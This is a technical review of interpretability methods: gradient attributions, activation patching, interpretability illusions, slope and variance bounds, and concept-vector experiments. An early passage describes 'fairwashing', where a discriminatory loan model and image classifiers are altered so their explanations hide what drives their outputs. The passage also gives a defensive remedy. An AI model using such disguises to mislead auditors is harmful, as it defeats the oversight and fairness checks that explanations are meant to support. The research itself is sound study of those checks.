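Images and activations usually have far fewer ways of varying than they have coordinates, so they lie on or near a thin surface in a high-dimensional space. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that the two-variable example generalises to any smooth surface. Near a surface with d dimensions, we can choose coordinates so that the first d run along it and the others are zero on it. Then take

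F = f(x₁, …, x_d) + Σ vₖxₖ,

where the sum runs over the coordinates that are zero on the surface. The added terms vanish on the data, so F gives the same outputs as f, but its slope across the surface in direction k is vₖ, which we can choose freely. The rest of the proof joins such local pieces into one smooth function.

If the data lie on a d-dimensional surface in a space of D dimensions, and D is much larger than d, a function's values on the data leave almost all of its gradient undetermined. Suppose that no slope exceeds ½ in size, in either the original function or the desired gradient. A new function with the same values on the data can then match the desired gradient to within a mean squared difference of d/D, because only the d slopes along the surface can be wrong, each by at most 1. For 784-pixel images on a 14-dimensional surface, this bound is 0.018.

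Anders and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bank that scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The weights make the discrimination obvious. Now the bank adds a third input, taxes, which always equal 0.4 × income. Because 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights on gender, income and taxes become 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000, and gender now looks negligible. Multiplying each weight by its input doesn't help, since an applicant with an income of 1 gets 400.1 points for income and −400 for taxes. Ablation is just as misleading, because setting taxes to zero changes that applicant's score by 400.

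The researchers then disguised image classifiers in a similar way. For each original network they trained a second one, penalising it for departing from the original's outputs and for any difference between its gradient-based explanation and a picture of the number 42. On three standard image data sets, the explanations came to resemble the 42, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Classification accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. The disguise also worked on test images and against integrated gradients.

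Their remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface. In the two-variable example, projecting (1 − c, c) onto the line x₂ = x₁ gives (½, ½) for every c. A linear probe with a small penalty learns the same weights from two copied units. So the projected gradient agrees with the correlational analysis, but it no longer predicts how the output changes when we change x₂ alone.

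In practice the surface is unknown, so researchers have to estimate it. For the simpler data sets, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat plane through each image's nearest neighbours. For CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, they had to train another network, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs. The projected explanations of the original and disguised networks looked alike, and training networks specifically to falsify the projected explanations was much less successful.

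These experiments show that gradients can be made misleading on purpose, but not how misleading they usually are. Projection also made the explanations of ordinary, undisguised networks less noisy, as we would expect if training had left the slopes in directions leading off the surface more or less random. Srinivas likewise argues in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that the gradients of standard models carry little structure.

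Srinivas also describes how two networks can agree on every possible input but have different gradients with respect to their hidden activations. For example, we can multiply a hidden activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The outputs stay the same, but the gradient with respect to the activation shrinks by a factor of 10. Attribution patching still gives the same estimate, because it multiplies this gradient by the change in activation, which grows by a factor of 10. But a transformation that mixes several units also changes what it means to patch one of them.

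### Training for smoother gradients

As a fix, Srinivas recommends training networks to be robust, so that small changes to the input have little effect on the output. Robust image classifiers tend to have gradients that people find meaningful. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute this to the networks being more robust to changes that leave the data surface than to changes along it. If the slopes off the surface are small compared with those along it, the gradient lies roughly along the surface.

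They found this pattern in networks trained with a penalty on the size of the gradient, with random noise, and with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. Networks with more of this off-surface robustness also had gradients closer to those of generative models, and the researchers used this closeness to measure alignment with human perception. But too much robustness reduces both accuracy and alignment, because a network that responds to nothing has no useful slopes along the surface either.

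In the two-variable example, the gradient is shortest at c = ½, where it lies exactly along the data. Patching x₂ then changes the output by half of the change in x₂. Robust training can therefore make correlations and gradients agree by making the network rely on both copies equally. But this doesn't help a researcher understand an existing network with c = 0.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trace much of the noise in image gradients to the kink in ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They trained otherwise identical networks with smoothed versions of ReLU and used average spatial frequency to measure how grainy the gradients were. The smoother the activation function, the less grainy the gradients were on average across ten random starts for each data set.

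A common alternative is to smooth the explanation after training, for example by averaging the gradients at many noisy copies of an image. This average is the gradient of a different function, a version of the network's output blurred by noise. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the resulting discrepancy an "explanation gap" and measure it by the difference in spatial frequency. This measure of faithfulness is limited, since two equally grainy explanations could highlight entirely different pixels and have no gap.

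### Patched activations that no input produces

Interventions can also produce activations that never occur on the data. If x₂ always equals x₁, patching in a different x₂ from another input breaks that equality. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that, with enough patches of single coordinates, some results will fall outside the region of natural activations unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre.

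The researchers also checked three methods used on language models: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching along learned directions. They measured the earth mover's distance between altered and natural activations, which is the least average movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. For all three methods, this distance exceeded the distance between two samples of natural activations.

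Moving an activation to a value that doesn't occur on the data can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding any v with Wv = 0 changes nothing later in the network. Likewise, if later layers depend only on the sign of a coordinate, its size can take an unnatural value without affecting them.

The harmful case is a patch that produces the expected answer through a part of the network that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues construct an example with four activations and three units:

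- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive. Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 and 0.5. Inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both score 0. The unit u₃ is zero in all four cases.

The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which scores 0.5, so the answer changes to "A", as intended. But the whole score comes from u₃, a unit that plays no part in how the network recognises class A.

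Grant and colleagues add that the effect disappears if we first move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations, and they conclude that the departure from the data caused the effect. The nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class-A activations, which scores 0 and isn't classified as class A. However, no input produces this point either, so a mixture of natural activations can still depart from the data.

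An unnatural activation can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the network gives a third answer, "C", when a separate context signal is strong enough. The signal has to exceed 1.25 without the patch, but 0.75 is enough with it, because u₃ also adds to the score for "C". A researcher who tested the patch only with weak signals would miss this effect.

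To reduce such risks, Grant and colleagues train interventions with a penalty that pulls the patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. In a synthetic task, training on this penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and found directions that transferred better to new classes. The researchers warn that the penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out, and that a departure from the data may undermine one claim about a network and be irrelevant to another.

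### A direction that passes every test

In the most debated example, correlation, gradient and patching all agree, but arguably on the wrong answer. It comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They study patching along a single direction v, which replaces only the activation's coordinate along v:

a becomes a + (v·a′ − v·a)v.

Their example is a network with three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output y = 2h₂ + h₃, so the input reaches the output only through h₃. They call h₁ "disconnected" because it varies with the input but has no effect on y, and h₂ "dormant" because it would affect y but never varies. The last column of the table gives the output when we run the network on x = 1 and patch from x = 5.

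| Direction | Correlation with y | Derivative of y | Output after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h₂ | none (constant) | 2 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (h₁ + h₂)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 | 5 |

The last direction combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one, and patching along it works as well as patching h₃. The difference in h₁ between the two inputs sets the size of the patch, which moves h₂ away from zero, something no input does. The regression slope of y on this coordinate is also 1.41, the same as the derivative. Patching h₁ and h₂ together, however, leaves the output at 1, which shows that the network does not use this direction on its data. All three kinds of analysis can therefore agree on a direction that the network does not use on its data.

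Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the names task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. The patch was meant to make the model act as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. The table shows how much the patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means that no preference remained.

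| What they patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. The layer's output weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later. Even after the layer's weights were replaced with random ones, there was a direction with a stronger effect.

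The evidence for the residual-stream direction is much stronger. It has a cosine of 0.78 with the gradient of the attention scores that determine which name the model copies, and patching along that gradient removes 111.5% of the preference. The direction found by the learned intervention is therefore close to the gradient, and natural activations also vary along it.

The distinction also matters for editing. Makelov and colleagues showed that a popular method of changing a fact by adjusting one layer's weights is nearly equivalent, in many layers, to intervening along a single direction, and that this intervention depends heavily on a disconnected part of the direction. This would explain why such edits succeed in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

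### Illusion or latent structure?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They first argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because even h₃ fails it. The part of h₃ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

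The calculation is correct, but patching along a direction requires a unit vector. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the shortfall, but it removes the shortfall, and the output is 5. The rescaled patch also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, because the output of a single-output network depends on only one direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. In GPT-2, where an MLP layer has hundreds of outputs, the test distinguishes the two learned directions.

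Their broader point does not depend on this calculation. There is no reason to expect natural activations to vary only in directions that affect later layers, so a genuine representation may well have a disconnected part. They also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak, since patching along the MLP direction changes the model's answer only about 4% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that several components often contribute to one answer. If patching each of three components removed half of the model's preference for that answer, patching all three together would reliably change it.

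We could also describe the toy network as carrying the input along two extra routes that always cancel. Patching along (h₁ + h₂)/√2 raises the output by 4, and patching along (h₁ − h₂)/√2 lowers it by 4. Makelov and colleagues concede that this description is possible but find it implausible for real networks, because such pairs of routes would have to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

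*Whose Effect Is It?*, from November 2026, generalises the cancellation. If we split a change in activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the others push the output back. For a single pair of inputs with gradient w and change in activation Δ, the largest effect of any one direction is

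½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|),

and the best direction lies halfway between w and Δ. In the toy network this is 2.08 times the effect of patching everything, so a patch from x = 5 into x = 1 would give 9.3. If w and Δ are at right angles, patching the whole activation has no effect to first order, but the halfway direction still does. This is the illusion of Makelov and colleagues in its purest form.

Training a direction to make the new answer as likely as possible favours such directions. In six small language models, learned directions had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations tested. Training directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead removed most of the excess. At 4,300 locations, the learned direction changed the output although patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another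 part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole activation is a useful check, but it doesn't reliably identify illusions. Patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also has a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream. Whole-activation patching can itself create unnatural combinations when it covers only some token positions. In Pythia-410M, patching two words of a sentence at one layer had about 120% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

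None of this settles whether a network's response to activations outside the data is part of what the network computes. Makelov and colleagues hold that an explanation should describe the route that information takes on real inputs, which a patch that opens a dormant route does not show. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Someone who wants to know how a network produces its present answers should not count routes that no input has used, but someone who plans to edit the network or use it on new data needs to know about them. The bank's two formulas, for example, make identical decisions only while everyone pays 40% tax. If the rate fell to 39%, the disguised formula would add 10 points to the score of an applicant with an income of 1, and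 the original would add none.

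## Does the limit on gradient size in training rule out disagreement?

The data leave most of a network's slopes undetermined, but training might still keep them small. Very steep networks are hard to train, so the networks that people use may have only moderate slopes. An activation that barely varies would then barely affect the output, and researchers could rule out most directions from their variances alone. The argument has four steps:

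1. Swapping an activation's coordinate along a direction changes the output by at most the size of the swap times the steepest slope on the way.
2. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 therefore needs a slope near 100 to matter as much as one with a standard deviation of 1 and a slope of 1.
3. Networks with exploding gradients, which grow rapidly from layer to layer in the backward pass, train badly.
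4. Trained networks should therefore rarely have such slopes, and low-variance directions should rarely matter.

The first two steps are correct and the third is largely true, but the fourth does not follow from them.

### Variance times slope

Let c = v·a be an activation's coordinate along a direction v, and let c′ be its value on another input. Patching along v moves the activation in a straight line, so

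|M(a + (c′ − c)v) − M(a)| ≤ s · |c′ − c|,

where s is the steepest slope of M along v on that line. Tanner, in *Random DNN*, a set of lecture slides from Oxford, gives a similar bound for small changes in any direction.

For two random inputs, the root mean square of c′ − c is 1.41 times the standard deviation of c. If the standard deviation and the slope are both 1, a typical swap changes the output by at most about 1.41. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the same change requires a slope of 100.

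Some interventions can change c by a large amount even when its variance is low. If c always lies between 4.99 and 5.01, setting it to zero changes it by about 5. In steering, the researcher chooses the size of the change.

Many small effects can also add up. Suppose 4,000 uncorrelated coordinates each have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the output has a slope of 1 along each. Together they give the output a standard deviation of 0.63, though each alone would give it only 0.01.

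### Why steep slopes disturb training

Training uses gradients with respect to weights, while the bound concerns slopes with respect to activations. To connect the two, let a layer compute h = Wa + b from its input a, and let E be the training loss. Raising the weight Wᵢⱼ by a small ε raises hᵢ by εaⱼ, so

∂E/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂E/∂hᵢ) · aⱼ.

A layer's weight gradient is the gradient at its output times its input, so a large gradient at h usually means a large update to the weights that produce h.

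We can work out how large an update is too large. For one training example with the loss ½(M − y)², let e = M − y be the error and let s be the length of the gradient of M at h. To first order, and counting only this layer's weights, a training step with learning rate η changes the error from e to

(1 − η|a|²s²) e.

The error grows if η|a|²s² is more than 2. With |a| = 10 and η = 0.001, this happens once the slope s exceeds about 4.5, and a slope of 100 would multiply the error by −999. The best support for the argument is that the disturbance to training grows with the square of the slope, while the effect of a swap grows only in proportion to the slope.

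The link is weaker for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers and language models use, because it flattens out as the model becomes confident. If the model chooses between two answers and gives the correct one probability p, the loss has slope −(1 − p) and curvature p(1 − p) with respect to the difference in scores. The stability condition becomes η|a|²s²p(1 − p) < 2. At p = 0.999, this allows a slope s of up to about 141, so s = 100 would no longer disrupt training. The gradient of the loss at h would be only 0.1, and a researcher monitoring the size of the loss gradients would see nothing unusual.

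The optimiser matters too. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, so each weight moves by about the learning rate however steep the slope. With Adam, a slope of 100 changes the output about 100 times as much as a slope of 1, compared with 10,000 times as much under plain gradient descent.

### Smoothness from stable training

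Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, turn the link between weight gradients and slopes into a theorem about trained networks. Let f be the network's output, W₁ its first weight matrix and δ the gradient of f at the first layer's output. The gradient with respect to the input x is W₁ᵀδ, and the gradient with respect to W₁ has length |δ||x|. Therefore

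|∇ₓf| ≤ (‖W₁‖ / |x|) · |∇f with respect to W₁|,

where ‖W₁‖ is the most that W₁ can stretch a vector.

If the network fits its training data exactly and the loss is the squared error, the sum of the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian with respect to the weights equals the average squared weight gradient of f over the training examples. The weight gradients are therefore small on average if the loss curves gently around the solution. The inequality then implies that the input gradients are also small on average, provided that W₁ is not too large and no input is too close to zero.

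Training favours gently curved solutions because it is unstable at sharply curved ones. In the simplest case, the weight gradients of different examples are at right angles to each other. If training processes one example at a time with a learning rate of 0.1, a solution is stable only if every weight gradient has a squared length below 2/0.1 = 20, or a length below about 4.5. But if each step averages over all 50,000 examples, a single example's gradient can have a squared length of up to 1,000,000, or a length of 1,000. The average can therefore stay small even when a few examples have very large gradients.

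Ma and Ying's experiments are consistent with this. They trained a fully connected network on pictures of clothing and a convolutional network on small colour photographs, with various learning rates and batch sizes. Across the trained networks, the sizes of the weight gradients and the input gradients were strongly correlated. High learning rates and small batches tended to make both smaller.

The theorem has a gap, though, because the bound contains ‖W₁‖. In a linear model f = w·x, the gradient with respect to the weights is x, whatever the weights are. A linear model with the input gradient (−999, 1,000) is therefore just as stable as one with the input gradient (1, 0). The first model is like the one that agreed with f = x₁ on all data with x₂ = x₁. Gradient descent from small starting weights would not reach the first model on such data, but for a reason other than stability.

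The theorem is also difficult to apply to a language model, which cannot fit its training text exactly because the next word is often uncertain. The same algebra works for any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, but many layers take their input from the residual stream, which also has a direct path to the output, so no single weight matrix limits the slope there.

### One number for wide random networks

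The theory of random networks seems to offer a more direct link between correlations and gradients. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied very wide networks before any training. Each layer multiplies its input by random Gaussian weights, adds random biases and applies a nonlinearity φ. The weights have variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in the previous layer. The length of the hidden vector soon settles down, often within four layers, to a value at which its coordinates have mean square q. From then on, one number describes how small differences grow:

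χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q z)²], where z is a standard Gaussian.

χ is the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared length of a small change to a hidden vector in a random direction. It also determines how the correlation between two inputs changes from layer to layer, where the correlation is the dot product of their hidden vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. If two hidden vectors of length |h| differ by a small vector u, their correlation is 1 − |u|²/(2|h|²), so multiplying |u|² by χ also multiplies the gap between the correlation and 1 by χ. All inputs end up with nearly the same hidden vector when χ is below 1, while similar inputs drift apart when it is above 1.

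*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz et al., 2016) showed that χ also controls the gradients. The backward pass multiplies by the transposes of the same Jacobians, and a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values. If the layers have equal widths, the squared size of the gradient therefore changes by an average factor of χ per layer. Over 50 layers, χ = 0.9 shrinks it to 0.5% of its original value and χ = 1.1 multiplies it by 117.

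This doesn't prove that correlational and gradient-based analyses agree. If we put the recorded activations in a table with one row per input and one column per unit, χ concerns the similarity of two rows, whereas a covariance matrix or a probe depends on how the columns vary together. Duplicating every unit gives each column an identical copy but leaves the correlation between any two inputs unchanged. We therefore can't use the theory to distinguish a unit that the network uses from an unused copy.

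The experiments also suggest that gradient size doesn't determine whether a network can train. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on images and found that the maximum trainable depth was about six times the "correlation length", the number of layers over which the correlation between two inputs moves most of the way to its final value. For χ = 0.9, the correlation length is 9.5 layers, so the maximum depth is about 57.

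Experiments with dropout, which silences random units during training, separated the two explanations by showing that networks can fail to train even when their gradients don't explode. With dropout, gradients can keep a stable size across many layers, but the correlations between inputs still converge within a limited depth. Silencing 1% of units limited training to about 100 layers, and the correlation length predicted which networks would train.

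For transformers, *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) replaces χ with two settings, the initial scale of the query and key weights and the strength of the residual connections. If the residual connections are too weak, all tokens in a sequence end up with nearly the same activation. If the query and key weights are too large, attention concentrates on a few arbitrary tokens. In the paper's tests, 60-layer models that started in either condition failed to learn from a collection of short stories.

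Both theories describe networks at the start of training. They predict whether training will work, but not which slopes the trained network will have.

### One steep direction among thousands

Exploding gradients do cause trouble in large models. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied a 27-billion-parameter language model with hyper-connections, which replace the residual stream with several parallel streams and learned matrices that mix them. Multiplied together across many layers, these matrices amplified signals by a factor of up to about 3,000, compared with 1 for an ordinary residual connection. Around step 12,000, the loss suddenly rose and the gradients became unstable. To prevent this, the researchers allowed only mixing matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Products of such matrices have the same property, so the amplification can't build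 up with depth.

But a slope of 100 along only one direction has a much smaller effect on training. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. If the output has a slope of 1 along each of them, the gradient has length 64. Raising one slope to 100 increases the length to 119. By the stability condition for a squared error, this lowers the highest safe learning rate by a factor of 3.4. Training would be slower, but the gradients would not be exploding. Researchers have also measured directions in trained networks that matter despite their low variance.

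Theories based on averages miss such directions. *Controlling the variance of the Jacobian's spectrum and Rank-Collapse of Attention layers*, a later set of slides by Tanner, gives a formula for the variance of the Jacobian's squared singular values. For a 50-layer linear network with Gaussian weights and χ = 1, their mean is 1 but their variance is 50. The network is stable on average, but it stretches some directions far more than others. With orthogonal weight matrices, the variance would be zero.

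Narrow networks are even less predictable. *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise To Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* (2018) proves that in random ReLU networks, the variance of the squared entries of the Jacobian grows exponentially with the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths. This sum is 1 for a network with 100 layers of 100 units, and 0.1 if each layer has 1,000 units instead.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) instead trained transformers with a guaranteed limit on their slopes by restricting how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a guaranteed maximum slope below 10 predicted 21% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39% for an ordinary transformer. Matching the ordinary transformer's accuracy required raising the guaranteed maximum to 10²⁶⁴.

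The real slopes are probably far below this figure, which assumes the worst case at every layer. Still, such a guarantee rules out little. Successful training doesn't determine the slopes either. Newhouse and colleagues also trained two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate, with guaranteed maximum slopes of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The first was more accurate on images altered to cause mistakes, so at least part of the difference in steepness was real.

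Researchers can use attribution patching to estimate whether a low-variance direction matters. It should usually predict the effect of swaps along such a direction well, because those swaps are short.

### Small activations with steep slopes

Variance and slope also depend on an activation's scale, which is arbitrary. Dividing a hidden unit's activation by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 changes a standard deviation of 1 to 0.01 and a slope of 1 to 100, but leaves the network's outputs and the effects of patching unchanged.

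*The exploding gradient problem demystified* (Philipp, Song and Carbonell, 2017) shows that any network that trains successfully can be rescaled so that its Jacobians grow exponentially with depth. The rescaled network reaches the same error in the same number of steps if we also rescale each layer's weight gradients to compensate.

An experiment in McGreivy's *Myths about exploding gradients* supports the same point. McGreivy trained five-layer ReLU networks without biases to recognise handwritten digits, multiplying the usual starting weights by factors from 0.01 to 100. McGreivy also rescaled the outputs to their normal size and chose learning rates that kept the relative size of the first update the same. All the networks learned at exactly the same speed. With a factor of 0.1, the activations after three layers start out 1,000 times smaller than usual, and the slopes of the output with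 respect to them are 1,000 times larger.

Weight gradients can hide such slopes because each one is the slope multiplied by the layer's input. If activations double with each layer in the forward pass and gradients double with each layer in the backward pass, the two effects cancel, so every layer's weight gradient has the same size. McGreivy found this pattern in ReLU networks with large starting weights. Only the bias gradients, which aren't multiplied by an activation, exploded.

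Normalisation can also give a unit that varies little a steep slope inside an ordinary network. Batch normalisation divides each unit by its own standard deviation, so a unit with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a slope of 100. The division step in a transformer's normalisation leaves the relative sizes of the coordinates unchanged, but the learned factors that often follow it can make a small coordinate large.

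### What counts as an explosion?

Whether a network can train successfully with large gradients depends partly on how we define exploding gradients. McGreivy distinguishes gradients that grow from layer to layer, gradients that grow from one training step to the next, numbers too large for the computer to represent, and gradients that are just large. Philipp and colleagues note that researchers also disagree about whether to measure the length of the gradient, the size of its components or the eigenvalues of each layer's Jacobian. Making a layer wider can shrink the components while hardly changing the length.

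They propose a measure that rescaling doesn't affect, the gradient scale coefficient:

GSC = (typical stretch of J) · |a| / |y|.

J is the Jacobian of a later layer's output y with respect to an activation a, and its typical stretch is the root mean square of |Ju| over random unit vectors u. The coefficient is the relative change in y divided by the relative change in a, so it is 5 if a random 1% change in a changes y by 5%.

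Philipp and colleagues computed it for seven kinds of random network with 50 layers. It grew exponentially with depth in four of them, including three that used normalisation. It didn't grow exponentially in plain ReLU or tanh networks, but it did when batch normalisation was added to either. Philipp and colleagues argue that this growth makes very deep networks harder to train, and that rescaling gradients doesn't solve the problem.

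This is the best version of step 3, since a change of units doesn't invalidate it. But the coefficient averages over random directions, so one steep direction among 4,096 would barely change it. The coefficient also uses the length of the activation rather than its variation over the data, so a unit that stays close to 5 counts as large even if its standard deviation is 0.01.

### Training makes some directions steeper

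A network's steepest slope depends on how steep each layer is and on how the directions they stretch line up. Suppose two layers each stretch one direction by a factor of 10 and shrink all directions at right angles to it by the same factor. The steepest combined slope is 100 if the first layer's stretched output lies along the direction the second layer stretches, but only 1 if it lies at right angles to that direction.

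In *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (Lowell and Kastner, 2024), training moved networks towards the first case. Lowell and Kastner trained 368 six-layer networks on images, heart recordings and sentences, and split the growth of the steepest slope into factors. The factor for the alignment between layers grew by up to 29 times, while the combined factor for the layers' own steepest slopes grew by at most 4 times. Both figures are for squared slopes. By the end of training, small changes along a few input directions could cause large changes in the output.

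More training data produced more alignment. In one set of experiments on colour photographs, peak alignment grew roughly with the square root of the number of images. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) measures a related alignment in language models by comparing the singular vectors of the Jacobians of different transformer blocks.

These networks were trained with a method that follows the gradient almost continuously. Ordinary gradient descent takes larger steps, which limit how sharply the loss can curve before training becomes unstable. Lowell and Kastner believe this also limits the alignment, so training does restrict slopes somewhat. But in ordinary training the curvature typically rises until it reaches that limit, so we shouldn't expect the slopes of trained networks to stay well below the steepest that training allows, or to stay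 as they were at random initialization.

### High variance without any effect

Even if training did rule out steep slopes, variance would still be a poor guide to which directions matter, because the bound sets only a maximum slope. A direction with a standard deviation of 100 has no effect if the slope along it is zero, as it is for h₂ in the copied-unit network.

Language models have a similar direction at their output. Adding the same number to every word's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. The average score could therefore vary widely from one input to the next without affecting any prediction.

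## Are the directions that vary most the ones the network uses?

Suppose a layer has two independent coordinates with a mean of zero. One, x₁, has a standard deviation of 10, and the other, x₂, has a standard deviation of 0.1. The later layers compute two outputs, 0.01x₁ and 5x₂. Almost all of the layer's variance, 99.99%, comes from x₁. But the outputs have variances of 0.01 and 0.25, so x₂ causes 96% of their total variance.

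Several common tools would give almost no weight to x₂. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, which is the unit vector v that maximises vᵀSv, where S is the covariance matrix of the activations. It then finds the direction of greatest variance at right angles to v, and so on. Researchers usually keep only the first few of these directions, called principal components. A sparse autoencoder is trained to keep the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction small. Leaving out x₂ would add only 0.01 to the average squared error, compared with 100 for x₁. Similarity scores compare networks using the dot products between each network's activations on different inputs, and x₂ contributes almost nothing to these products.

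We could instead rank the coordinates by variance times squared slope, which gives 0.01 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. Slope alone would not be enough, because a direction can be steep even if no input moves the activations along it, like the dormant unit in Makelov and colleagues' example.

### Seven percent of a concept vector

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found a large mismatch between variance and effect in Claude. To get a vector for a concept, they asked the model to "Tell me about" it, recorded the residual stream just before the answer, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into the best approximation they could find using 16 Jacobian-lens vectors with no negative weights, and a remainder. The approximation typically made up only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

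To compare the two parts, the researchers prompted the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the vector for its chosen item with the vector for another item outside its ten most likely answers.

| What they swapped | How often the new item reached the top five answers |
|---|---|
| Jacobian-lens vectors for the two words | 88% |
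| Lens part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

All the edits were the same size, so the table compares effects per unit of length. In the original concept vector, the remainder is about 3.6 times as long as the lens part, which might partly make up for its weaker effect per unit of length. In a second experiment, the researchers added one of the parts to the activations on the user's message and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. But the remainder rarely made the model report the concept, even at several times the strength that worked for the lens part.

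The small effect of swapping the remainder also depended on the lens directions. It disappeared when Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in every layer and at every position.

These tests favour the lens part because they measure which word the model outputs, and the lens vectors come from derivatives of word scores. The rest of the activation may well matter for other tasks. Lens vectors account for at most 10% of the variance in any layer's activations, and the model still writes fluently when researchers suppress them. It also continued a story in the past tense without the word "past" appearing in the lens readings. The high-variance part of a concept vector may therefore still be useful, though it has little to do with whether the model can name the concept.

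### An easy feature and a hard one

In a language model, we rarely know how much each feature should matter. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) avoided this problem by training small networks to compute two unrelated features of the same input. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The trained networks computed both features perfectly, including on new inputs.

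The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. A later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clean clusters for the easy feature and no sign of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature.

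Interventions showed that the network used both features. For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the predicted activations with and without it, then added multiples of that difference to the network's activations or subtracted them. They could flip every answer about one feature without changing any answer about the other, except when they made extremely large changes along the hard feature's direction. Flipping answers about the hard feature took a smaller change. Its two values lie closer together in activation space, so the final layer must have a steeper slope in that direction to distinguish them as confidently.

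Part of the difference in variance comes from the order in which networks learn the features. They learn the easy feature first, and its variance keeps growing long after they have learned it. Training on the hard feature first reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

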